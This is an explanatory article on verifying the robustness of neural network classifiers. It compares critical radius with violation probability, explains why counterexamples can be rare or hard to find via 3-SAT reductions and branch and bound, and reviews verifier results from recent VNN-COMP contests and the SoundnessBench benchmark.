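An incomplete verifier already computes an upper bound on this quantity, so a single run gives the user some measure of degree. Computing the exact value takes more work than reaching a yes-or-no verdict, because the verdict depends only on the sign, and a verifier can stop as soon as its upper bound falls below 0.

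Comparing margins across networks is risky. If a developer multiplies all ten class scores of a network by 10, every prediction and critical radius stays the same, but the worst-case margin becomes ten times as large. The margin works better for comparing images on a single network, or where the score has a physical unit, such as the distance in metres by which two aircraft miss each other.

### Randomized smoothing certifies a radius

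Randomized smoothing produces a certified radius rather than a failure rate, even though it runs a network on thousands of noisy copies of an image.

The method builds a new classifier out of the original network. To classify an image, it adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, many times over, and returns the class that the network predicts most often. Suppose the network predicts "cat" for a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. Moving the image by a straight-line distance $d$ also moves the centre of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the share of "cat" predictions after the move is at least

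$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. This stays above one half, so "cat" remains the most common answer, for every move shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over 784 pixels, changes each pixel by about 0.02.

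In this example, the network fails on 1% of the noisy copies. The calculation uses that figure to show that no perturbation shorter than 0.58, even one chosen by an attacker, changes the smoothed classifier's answer. The guarantee does not cover the original network, which may have a counterexample much closer to the image.

Nobody can test every noisy copy, so the method estimates a lower limit for $p$ from a sample. An unlucky sample can make this limit too high and the certificate wrong. Users often set the chance of this at 0.1%, which is different from the chance that a random perturbation causes an error.

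### What distance leaves out

Critical radii, and the measures that summarise them, depend only on the nearest counterexample to each image. Two constructed networks show how much this can matter. The perturbations in the last row change each pixel independently by a uniformly random amount of up to 0.1.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Critical radius | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Verdict at ε = 0.06 | counterexample found | proved robust |
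| Verdict at ε = 0.1 | counterexample found | counterexample found |
| Violation probability at ε = 0.1 | $10^{-9}$ | 10% |

B is more robust than A when measured by distance, but A is more robust by a factor of a hundred million when measured by violation probability at ε = 0.1.

Very simple classifiers can have these values. Classifier B could read a single pixel and change its answer when that pixel brightens by at least 0.08, which happens in 10% of random perturbations. Classifier A could add up 44 pixels and change its answer when their total rises by at least 2.2. Brightening each of the 44 pixels by 0.05 is enough, but independent random changes raise the total that much only about once in a billion attempts.

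A critical radius barely constrains the violation probability in larger balls, because in high dimensions a ball's volume grows very quickly with its radius. With 784 pixels, halving the radius from 0.1 to 0.05 divides the volume by $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$. A proof of robustness up to 0.05 therefore covers almost none of the larger ball, where the violation probability could be practically 0 or practically 1.

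Distance ranks the networks correctly when the attacker knows the network and can choose any perturbation up to a limit. If the limit is 0.06, the attacker can defeat A but not B. If the limit is 0.1, the attacker can defeat both, and B's larger radius helps only if larger perturbations are harder to make or easier to notice.

For random noise that reaches 0.1, the ranking by probability is the useful one. Over a million noisy images like this one, B would make about 100,000 errors and A would almost certainly make none. Mangal (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argues for this kind of measure because real-world inputs come from non-adversarial distributions and practical networks are unlikely to meet a worst-case requirement. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) likewise proposes adversarial density, the share of a ball that counterexamples fill,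 as a measure of robustness.

The choice also depends on whether the errors are bounded. If a sensor's specification guarantees that no pixel is ever wrong by more than 0.07, B will never fail on this image, however the errors are distributed within that limit. A ranking by probability requires knowing that distribution, and the ranking can change with the radius. At ε = 0.07, B's violation probability is exactly 0, while A's is tiny but positive.

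Some systems face both kinds of perturbation. A face-recognition login, for example, has to cope with changes in lighting and with people trying to deceive it. Its developers would need the violation probability for the lighting changes and the critical radius for the attempts at deception, since neither number can be calculated from the other.

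## Why rare counterexamples can make the question hard

The second complaint against yes-or-no checks is about computing time. Suppose someone looks for a counterexample in the simplest way, by drawing random perturbations from the input model and running the network on each one. Every draw is a counterexample with probability $p$, the violation probability, so $n$ independent draws all miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this must be no more than 0.05:

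$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$.

| Violation probability | Samples for a 95% chance of a hit | Time at 100,000 network runs per second |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 2,995 | 0.03 seconds |
| $10^{-6}$ | 3 million | 30 seconds |
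| $10^{-12}$ | 3 trillion | 347 days |

### When sampling is enough

Sampling can settle the question if counterexamples are known to be either absent or reasonably common. Suppose a user knows that $p$ is either exactly 0 or at least some threshold τ. The user draws $n = \ln(1/\delta)/\tau$ samples and answers "counterexample found" if any of them is one, and "robust" otherwise. The first answer is always right. The second is wrong only if $p$ is at least τ and every sample missed, which has probability at most

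$$(1-\tau)^n \le e^{-\tau n} = \delta$$

With τ = 0.001 and an error probability δ of one in a million, 13,816 samples are enough. Making δ a thousand times smaller requires only 6,908 more, but making τ a thousand times smaller multiplies the number of samples by a thousand.

The formula does not include the dimension of the input, so an image with 784 pixels needs the same number of samples as a photograph with 150,528 values, although each run of the network may take longer for the photograph.

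The question is hard when $p$ is positive but below τ. Sampling will then probably find no counterexamples, so the user cannot tell this case from one where none exist.

Ordinary networks don't guarantee a useful τ. They are continuous, so if $s$ is clearly positive at one image, it is also positive at every image close enough to it, and $p$ cannot be 0. But if "close enough" means within 0.01 per pixel, that neighbourhood is guaranteed to fill only about $(0.01/0.1)^{784} = 10^{-784}$ of the volume of a ball of radius 0.1, even if the counterexample is well away from the edge. A sampler would have to use a τ that small.

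### Writing a logic puzzle as a network

Random search ignores the network's weights. A verifier can use them, so it might settle the cases below τ much faster. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gave strong evidence that no method can do this quickly for every network. It showed that verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a logic problem believed to have no fast general solution.

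A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. For example:

$$(a \text{ or } b \text{ or not } c) \ \text{ and } \ (\text{not } a \text{ or } b \text{ or } c)$$

The first clause fails only when $a$ and $b$ are false and $c$ is true. The second fails only when $a$ is true and $b$ and $c$ are false. The other six of the eight possible assignments satisfy the formula.

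3-SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. It is also NP-complete, which means that a fast method for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

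The networks in question use the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, a neuron that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0, so that ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, give an encoding with one hidden layer. For the formula above, and shifted by a constant so that a violation means $s \ge 0$, it is

$$s(a,b,c) = |a-\tfrac12| + |b-\tfrac12| + |c-\tfrac12| - \tfrac32 - \mathrm{ReLU}(c-a-b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-c)$$

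Each input can be any number from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The possible inputs form the perturbation ball of radius ½ around the point (½, ½, ½), so this is an ordinary local robustness check. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The whole network has eight ReLUs.

The first four terms add up to 0 if every input is 0 or 1, and to less than 0 otherwise. At these corners of the ball, each of the two remaining ReLUs gives 0 if its clause is true and 1 if its clause is false. So $s$ is at most 0, and equals 0 only at the satisfying assignments.

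| Input (a, b, c) | What happens | $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | the centre of the ball | −1.5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | the first clause fails | −1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | the second clause fails | −1 |
| (0.9, 1, 0) | $a$ is neither 0 nor 1 | −0.1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | both clauses hold | 0, a counterexample |

The network has six counterexamples, one for each satisfying assignment. Each further clause on these three variables can rule out one more corner as a counterexample. With seven different clauses, one counterexample remains, and with all eight, the network is robust on the whole ball.

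The same construction turns any 3-SAT formula into a network, so a verifier that quickly settled every such network would also solve 3-SAT quickly. A formula with 100 variables becomes a network with 200 ReLUs plus one per clause, and its input ball has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, corners.

Sälzer and Lange repaired the original proof in two places. Katz and colleagues had added a small group of neurons meant to force each input to be very close to 0 or 1, but it also allows every number in between. The absolute values above do this correctly. The proof that verification is in NP was also incomplete. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the short proof of a "yes" answer without showing that it can always be written with few enough digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once that list is fixed, the network is linear, and standard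 methods can quickly check for a counterexample. Verification is therefore fast for networks whose number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

### A promise of at most one counterexample

Because counterexamples match satisfying assignments, we can ask what happens when there are very few of either. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of matching to study the problem of counting violations. Knowing that there is at most one counterexample might seem to make it easier to decide whether there are any.

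Valiant and Vazirani (1986), in *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions*, proved that telling logical formulas with no solution from those with exactly one is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary formula has a solution, if algorithms may use random numbers.

Their proof removes solutions by adding conditions such as "an odd number of these variables are true", with the variables chosen at random. Each condition removes about half of the remaining solutions. In the example, requiring an odd number of $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be true reduces the six solutions to two, (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Also requiring $a$ to be true leaves only (1, 1, 1).

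The right number of conditions depends on how many solutions the formula has, which nobody knows in advance, so the method tries every number up to the number of variables. If the original formula has a solution, there is at least a one-in-four chance that one of the new formulas has exactly one solution. Adding conditions cannot create a solution if the original formula has none. Repeating the method twenty times reduces the chance of missing a solution to about 0.3%.

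One can rewrite the added conditions as three-variable clauses without changing the number of solutions, and then encode the result as a network. A verifier that quickly gave the correct answer for every ball with at most one counterexample would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, something almost nobody expects to exist.

This does not show that balls with one counterexample are the hardest. In *The Complexity of Unique k-SAT*, Calabro, Impagliazzo and colleagues (2003) point out that rewriting the conditions as short clauses can square the number of variables. Formulas with one solution could therefore be much easier than general ones, though still hard, without contradicting Valiant and Vazirani's theorem. Calabro and colleagues narrowed this gap by proving that if formulas with one solution did not require exponential time, formulas with many solutions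 would not either, even with clauses longer than three variables.

They also describe two conflicting intuitions about the number of solutions. A single solution is hard to find among many candidates, but many unrelated solutions might hinder an algorithm that works by narrowing in on one. For one well-known algorithm, they proved a guarantee that improves as the number of solutions grows. The algorithm goes through the variables in random order and guesses each value unless a clause forces it. On a 3-SAT formula with $n$ variables and $k$ solutions, it needs on average at most $(2^n/k)^{2/3}$ attempts, compared with $2^n/k$ for guessing whole assignments.

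With 30 variables and one solution, that is about a million attempts, compared with a billion for random sampling. With 32,768 solutions, it is about a thousand instead of 33,000. Rarer solutions still take longer to find, but the increase is smaller than with random sampling.

### How far the hardness extends

Later results show that several restrictions do not make verification easy in general. Sälzer and Lange proved that it stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved that it is NP-complete even when the input is one number between 0 and 1 and each layer has only four neurons. The network can have many layers, and the digits of its input encode a whole assignment of true and false values. In base 4, the digit 1 stands for true and 3 for false, so (true, true, false) becomes 0.113, which is 0.359375 in decimal.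 Verification is fast, however, when each layer has only one neuron.

The difficulty therefore comes from the rarity of counterexamples, not from high dimension. Even a network with a single input can be hard to verify if counterexamples are rare, whereas sampling settles the question in any dimension if they are absent or common.

A verifier could go through every region in which a ReLU network computes a single linear function. A network with ten inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons may have on the order of $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ such regions. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that no method can do much better than this in general, assuming that 3-SAT requires exponential time.

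*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that proving a property holds for every input, as complete verifiers do, is coNP-complete. A counterexample is a short proof that a network is not robust, but if NP and coNP differ, as most researchers believe, some robust networks have no short proof of robustness.

These worst-case results mean that no method is likely to be fast on every network, but they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. Katz and colleagues tested their own verifier on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which have up to $2^{300}$ on-off patterns. It never had to split anywhere near all 300 neurons, and it ruled out large parts of the search space without examining them.

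### Rare does not mean hard to find

The 784-pixel classifier shows that counterexamples can be very rare and still easy to find. A gradient attack needs only one step on both the margin-1 image and the margin-70 image, although random search would need more than $10^{134}$ times as many samples on the margin-70 image as on the margin-1 image.

Even without gradients, rare counterexamples may be in places that are easy to search. Suppose a 3-SAT network has 20 variables and one satisfying assignment, and $s \ge -\tfrac14$ counts as a violation, so that the counterexamples fill a small volume instead of a single point. They all lie within a total distance of ¼ from one corner and fill at most $(\tfrac14)^{20}/20!$ of the ball, which is less than $4 \times 10^{-31}$. Random sampling would need about $10^{31}$ draws to find one. But the ball has only $2^{20}$ corners, about a million, and a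 computer that runs the network 100,000 times per second could try them all in about ten seconds.

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, random sampling missed every violation of eight car-collision properties of a small trained network. Yet when Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) ran complete verifiers on the same test set in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, most of the verifiers settled every property within about ten seconds. Extreme rarity alone therefore did not make the question hard for this network, though the result may not hold for a large one.

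Rare counterexamples are hard for an attack to find when the gradients do not lead to them. In the two-clause network, the input (0.1, 0.2, 0.9) is near the corner where the first clause fails. Moving $a$ towards 0 raises $|a - \tfrac12|$, but it also raises ReLU(c − a − b) by the same amount, so $s$ stays at exactly −1. The same happens with $b$ and $c$, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

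When seven clauses leave only one counterexample, every other corner is a local maximum where $s = -1$. An attack that takes small gradient steps from a random start succeeds only if it starts in the one-eighth of the ball closest to the satisfying corner, and otherwise stops at $s = -1$. It can try again from a new start, but with more variables, the starting region that leads to success could be a far smaller share of the ball.

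### Branch and bound, step by step

When attacks fail, a complete verifier has to search the ball systematically. Bunel and colleagues illustrate branch and bound with a network that has two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and two ReLUs:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2)$$

The task is to prove that $h_1 + h_2$ stays below 5, so the property function is $s = h_1 + h_2 - 5$. The following proof uses simple ranges as bounds.

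1. **Bound the whole ball.** The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between −4 and 4, so each ReLU gives at most 4. This yields $s \le 4 + 4 - 5 = 3$, which is above 0 and proves nothing.
2. **Branch.** The verifier splits the problem at the point where the first ReLU switches on or off, which gives one part with $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and one with $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$.
3. **Bound the first part.** Here $h_1$ is at most 4. The second ReLU receives a number that is never positive, so $h_2 = 0$ and $s \le 4 + 0 - 5 = -1$. This part holds no counterexample.
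4. **Bound the second part.** Now $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2$ is at most 4, so again $s \le -1$. No parts remain, and the property is true.

The first bound was too high because it allowed both ReLUs to reach 4 at once, which cannot happen. A tighter bounding method, which replaces each ReLU with a few linear constraints, proves the property without any split.

Two ReLUs have four on-off patterns, but the verifier examined only two cases, because fixing the first neuron also fixed the second. *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that $N$ ReLUs have up to $2^N$ patterns and that verifiers avoid most of them by detecting neurons that are always on or always off within a part. With 50 neurons that could each be on or off, a verifier whose bounds never ruled out any cases would have to check about $10^{15}$ of them.

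Changing the limit of 5 shows what else affects the amount of computation. If the limit is 9, the first bound is $s \le -1$ and the proof ends without a split. If the limit is 3, the input (2, 2) gives $h_1 = 4$ and $s = 1$, which is a counterexample. The verifier can stop as soon as it tries that input, without checking the part with $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) explains that a single counterexample ends the search, but a proof needs a good enough bound on every part.

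In this small network, one split made the bounds exact. Often they improve only gradually, and then the cost depends on how close $s$ comes to 0. Take a network with one input between 0 and 1 that computes

$$s(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - m$$

for some small positive $m$. The true value is always $-m$. Simple ranges miss the cancellation, as they did with $a - a$ earlier, so on an interval of width $w$ the upper bound is $w - m$. This is below 0 only when $w$ is less than $m$. If the verifier keeps halving the intervals, it needs 16 of them for $m = 0.1$, 128 for $m = 0.01$ and 1,024 for $m = 0.001$.

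If ten inputs each contribute such a pair of ReLUs and $m = 0.1$, every side of every part must be shorter than 0.01. Repeatedly halving each input range to a width of 1/128 produces $128^{10}$ parts, or about $10^{21}$. A bounding method that accounted for the cancellation would need only one part. The network has no counterexamples in any of these cases, so the difference in computation comes entirely from the bounds and the margin.

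Measurements on real networks also show that the violation probability alone does not determine how long a check takes. Katz and colleagues checked a collision-avoidance network around one input at five radii. The network was robust at all five, so the violation probability was 0 each time, yet the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at 0.1. Around another input, their verifier took 609 seconds to prove robustness at 0.025 but 24 seconds to find a counterexample at 0.05.

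Better algorithms can reduce the time needed to solve the same problem. On 188 properties of the collision-avoidance networks, Katz and colleagues' verifier settled 79% within two hours each. The best method from Bunel and colleagues settled 98% within one hour each, and reached 79% in about a hundredth of the time the older verifier took. Bunel and colleagues attribute the gain to tighter bounds and better choices of where to split.

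### Absent, rare and hidden

When a search finds no counterexamples, there may be none, they may be rare, or the attack may be unable to find them.

If the ball contains no counterexamples, even the strongest attack can't settle the question, and the verifier has to prove that the whole ball is safe. Webb and colleagues complained about this case, and their complaint holds for many large networks. But a proof can be quick if the bounds are tight enough for the margin, as with the limit of 9 above.

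Rarity by itself implies only that random sampling needs about $3/p$ runs to find a counterexample with 95% probability, where $p$ is the chance that a single run finds one. A gradient attack may still find one immediately.

Counterexamples are **hidden** if attacks fail to find them, which depends on both the attack and the network. An attack with many random starts would find a common counterexample by chance. If 10,000 independent starts all fail, $p$ is probably below about 0.0003, by the same calculation as before. Counterexamples that stay hidden from such a persistent attack must therefore be fairly rare, although attacks can sometimes find rare ones too.

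Networks can be deliberately trained to have hidden counterexamples. *SoundnessBench* contains 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. For each counterexample, the developers chose a random perturbation within the ball and a random wrong class. They trained the network to give that wrong answer at the chosen point and to resist gradient attacks everywhere else. The two aims conflict, because learning to resist a new attack often undid what the network had learned about earlier ones. The developers therefore trained on perturbations from several recent rounds together.

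They also limited how far the wrong class's score could rise above the right one's at the planted point, because a large difference made the counterexample easier for attacks to find. After training, they ran a stronger attack and discarded every case in which it succeeded. A version of this benchmark appeared in the field's 2025 contest. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every problem in that version has a counterexample.

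When a counterexample exists but the attack has failed to find it, the verifier has to split and bound part after part, much as it would if there were no counterexample. However finely it divides the part containing the counterexample, that part can never receive a bound below 0. Bunel and colleagues' method always works next on the part with the worst bound, which can lead it towards the counterexample even where the gradients do not. But if time runs out before it finds the counterexample, the user gets no answer.

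## How verifiers perform when counterexamples are hidden or absent

The network, the radius, the verifier and the time limit all affect how often a check ends with no answer. The most recent large set of measurements comes from VNN-COMP, an annual contest for verifiers, which ran thirteen tools on machines of equal cost in July 2026. Ladner and colleagues list each tool's result and running time on each check, so we can compare the time taken to find counterexamples with the time taken to prove there were none.

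### How often checks run out of time

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University proposed one of the 2026 benchmarks because complete verification had become a bottleneck in research on robust networks. Kaulen started from six image classifiers built by certified training, a family of methods that train a network so that a verifier's upper bound on $s$ stays low. Such networks should be easier to verify than ordinary ones. α,β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound verifier that won the contest in 2025 and 2026, checked each network on 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

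| Images | Network | ε | Accuracy without perturbation | Correct and proved robust | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | standard | 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
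| TinyImageNet | wide | 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 (about 5%) ran out of time. Together they used almost 35 days of computing and produced no answers.

Even a small share of unsettled images can make it unclear which network is more robust. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the standard network is robust on between 66.04% and 72.62% of the images, where the upper figure counts every unsettled image as robust. For the wide network, the range is 60.28% to 74.61%. The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide one may be robust on more images.

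Verifiers timed out far less often on the CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 than on those at 2/255, even though each ball was four times as wide. However, these were different networks, and the 8/255 ones were much less accurate on unperturbed images. Training for a large radius may have produced simpler networks with tighter bounds.

### Finding a counterexample usually takes less time than a proof

Kaulen's contest benchmark contains 60 of these checks, ten per network, selected by how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them. For each network, two checks had taken up to 10 seconds, two had taken 10 to 100 seconds, three had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three had timed out. Timeouts made up 30% of the benchmark, compared with 5% of the original checks, so success rates on it are a poor guide to performance on a typical image.

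α,β-CROWN did best, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a tool from Stony Brook University that came second in the contest, had 22 proofs and 11 counterexamples. All the tools together found counterexamples in 12 of the balls, which left 21 checks that no tool settled. At least three of those 21 were checks that α,β-CROWN had settled before the contest. The likely reason is time, since the contest allows six hours per benchmark, or an average of six minutes for each of the 60 checks.

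Each of the 12 counterexamples took at least one tool less than nine seconds to find. Proof times varied much more. α,β-CROWN finished some proofs in about two seconds but took 298 and 481 seconds on two others, which no other tool completed. Another tool, SuperSimple, found 11 of the 12 counterexamples but did not prove any balls robust.

The same difference appears on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. In the benchmark's first 100 checks, α,β-CROWN found each counterexample in about one second, while most of its proofs took about 19 seconds. The benchmark's developers had removed the images that a fast incomplete method could prove robust, which makes proofs look slower than they would be on a random sample.

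Across the contest's main track, the tool N2v found 1,045 counterexamples, 88% as many as α,β-CROWN. It completed 632 proofs, only 32% as many. (More than half of the counterexamples came from one benchmark of small text classifiers, so the first percentage mostly reflects easy cases.)

A benchmark called ReluSplitter shows that a proof can become harder even when the counterexamples stay exactly the same. Its developers rewrite a network so that it computes the same function with more neurons that could be either on or off. Suppose the input $z$ of a ReLU always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is always on and simply passes on $z$. The expression

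$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z-2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2-z) + 2$$

also always equals $z$, but now a verifier has two neurons that it may have to split. The rewritten network has the same critical radius and the same violation probability as the original.

Seven tools found all 24 counterexamples in this benchmark, which includes both original and rewritten networks. They completed between 9 and 96 of the 96 proofs. Another tool, ACT, completed 90 proofs but found only 18 counterexamples.

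These comparisons are biased because the running times include only counterexamples that some tool found. If a counterexample takes too long to find, the check is recorded as "no answer". The 21 unsettled balls in Kaulen's benchmark may contain counterexamples that every tool missed, or they may contain none. To find out how verifiers perform when counterexamples are hidden, researchers need networks for which they already know whether counterexamples exist.

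### Planting counterexamples and hiding them

Known answers also help catch false proofs. The contest usually has no independent record of the right answer, so it treats a proof as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every check in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, and no tool could refute any of them. *SoundnessBench* reports that the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

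The vision transformer benchmark was still in use in 2026, when ACT reported proofs for all 200 checks and the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, reported 123. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the benchmark's developers warn that it may fail to expose unsound verifiers because they removed almost every image for which an attack could find a counterexample.

*SoundnessBench* uses small networks and artificial data. Each input consists of 10, 25 or 75 random numbers between −1 and 1, with one of two classes assigned at random, and ε is 0.2 or 0.5. The benchmark's creators tried to plant a counterexample near each of ten inputs per network. Each planted perturbation moves every number up or down by at least 98% of ε, which puts the counterexample near a corner of the ball. Another ten inputs per network have no planted counterexample, so that tool developers cannot assume the right answer is always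 SAT.

To get wrong answers at the planted points and resistance to attacks elsewhere, training minimises the sum of two penalties. The first applies at each planted point $x^*$:

$$\max\big(0,\ \lambda - s(x^*)\big), \qquad \lambda = 0.01$$

If $s(x^*)$ is −0.5, the penalty is 0.51, and training pushes the score up. Once the score reaches 0.01, the penalty is 0 and no longer pushes the score up. Cross-entropy, the usual training penalty, has no such cutoff.

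The second penalty applies to the perturbations that an attack finds in each round of training. The attack starts from up to 150 random points and takes up to 150 gradient steps from each. The network has to classify the resulting perturbations correctly, along with those from up to 299 earlier rounds.

Both details were necessary. In tests on four settings, the networks hid an average of 5.8 to 10 out of ten counterexamples with the capped first penalty, but at most 1.2 with cross-entropy. They hid none when the second penalty used the perturbations from only the latest round or the latest ten rounds.

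After training, the developers ran a stronger attack with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps, as well as AutoAttack. Of the 260 planted points, 206 were found by neither attack.

To see why the attacks failed, the developers measured how far the planted points were from the nearest input that the network classifies correctly. The average distance was 0.00026 on one convolutional network with ε = 0.5 and 0.00073 on one vision transformer with ε = 0.2. Changing each input value by less than a thousandth was typically enough to make the network classify the input correctly. An ordinary image file, with 256 levels between −1 and 1, could not store the inputs that precisely.

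These distances do not give the violation probability, because the region of wrong answers may extend much farther in directions other than the shortest one. For the convolutional network, which has 25 inputs, a cube that reached only 0.00026 from its centre in every direction would fill about $10^{-82}$ of the ball. At the other extreme, if none of 1,000 uniformly random starting points was a counterexample, the violation probability is probably below 0.3%. Nobody measured where it lies between these extremes. The planted cases show that counterexamples can escape strong attacks, but not how rare they must be to do so.

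### What verifiers did with the planted cases

The developers ran 2023 and 2024 versions of four verifiers on nine network designs, with a limit of 100 seconds per check. Counting different settings, they tested seven configurations. In 42 of the 61 supported combinations of configuration and design, the verifier found none of the planted counterexamples. One verifier, PyRAT, found none on any design.

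The highest rate was 65%, for α,β-CROWN on networks with sigmoid neurons. This figure is misleading because it averages the rates of two networks, one with ten hidden counterexamples and the other with one. A tool that found only the second network's counterexample would have a rate of 50%.

The verifiers also performed poorly on the inputs that had no planted counterexample. On the networks with three convolutional layers, no configuration proved more than 20% of the balls around these inputs robust, even though the strong attacks had found no counterexample in any of them. These networks take at most 75 input values, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph.

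Some verifiers returned false proofs. On two networks with average pooling, an operation that replaces patches of an image with their averages, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each under one of its settings, "proved" robustness for all ten balls with a hidden counterexample. Both tools used the same software library to compute bounds, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when neighbouring patches overlapped or had gaps between them. Its developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou returned false proofs for one network with tanh neurons and for both vision transformers, and the exact cause remains unknown.

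A verifier can pass this test and still be unsound. The developers deliberately made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT skip a random share of the new parts at each step of branch and bound. On the four networks they tried, the tools produced no false proofs until they skipped 38% to 45% of the parts.

Newer tools did far better on the version of the benchmark used in the 2026 contest. It has 60 checks on two types of network, and Ladner and colleagues report these results:

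| Tool | Counterexamples found | Proofs | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 14 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 39 | 14 | 0 |
| N2v | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN settled 59 of the 60 checks. It was penalised on the last one, presumably because it submitted a counterexample that failed the organisers' test. The penalty cost it 150 points, so it scored 440 to Vibecheck's 530 despite settling six more checks.

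CORA found none of the 45 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found. It is harder to say how much the tools have improved, because the networks differ from the original 26. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed the benchmark, and every team could adjust its tool's settings for it.

On these checks, counterexamples took longer than proofs. In the first 44 checks, Vibecheck finished every proof in less than four seconds but needed between 6 and 128 seconds for each counterexample it found. α,β-CROWN needed at least 20 seconds for each counterexample, although some of its proofs took less than one. We can't tell from the running times whether an attack or branch and bound found the counterexamples. But counterexamples are not always found as quickly as they were on Kaulen's benchmark.

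### Counterexamples with a violation probability of zero

The contest's SAT ReLU benchmark should be among the hardest if rarity alone makes counterexamples hard to find. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built it from 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of which have a solution. The formulas have between 2 and 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. The encoding is similar to the one in the previous section, but the network has two outputs. The first must be at least 1, which requires every clause to be true, and the second must be at most 0, which requires every input to be exactly 0 or 1.

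Each counterexample is therefore an isolated point at a corner of the input region. A region with continuous inputs contains infinitely many other points, so the violation probability is exactly 0 even when a counterexample exists, and uniform random sampling would never find one.

Yet four tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright) settled all 100 checks correctly. Bright, from the University of Kent, took less than 1.5 seconds on each.

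This is compatible with the worst-case hardness results, because random formulas with at most 100 variables are small problems for modern logic solvers. As with the car-collision properties, the extreme rarity of counterexamples did not prevent quick answers.

The benchmark also gives evidence that checks are harder to complete when no counterexample exists. ACT, NNV, N2v and SobolBox each found at least 49 of the 50 counterexamples, but ACT completed only one of the 50 proofs and the other three completed none. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, NNV first runs the network on a fixed number of inputs and starts its slower analysis only if none of them is a counterexample. Only the slower analysis can prove that no counterexample exists.

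### Verdicts that change with rounding

Whether some counterexamples count depends on how a computer rounds numbers. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again, because the format cannot represent the exact sum. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting before adding 1 gives the correct answer, 1. If the true value of $s$ is very close to 0, one program may therefore find a counterexample where another, adding in a different order, finds none.

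Earlier contests dealt with this by accepting counterexamples that missed the requirements by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the question. Suppose the highest value of $s$ in a ball is −0.00005. The network is robust there, so a verifier that proves robustness is correct. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, another tool could submit the input with that score as a counterexample and also be correct. A tolerance on the input causes the same problem because it allows counterexamples just outside the ball.

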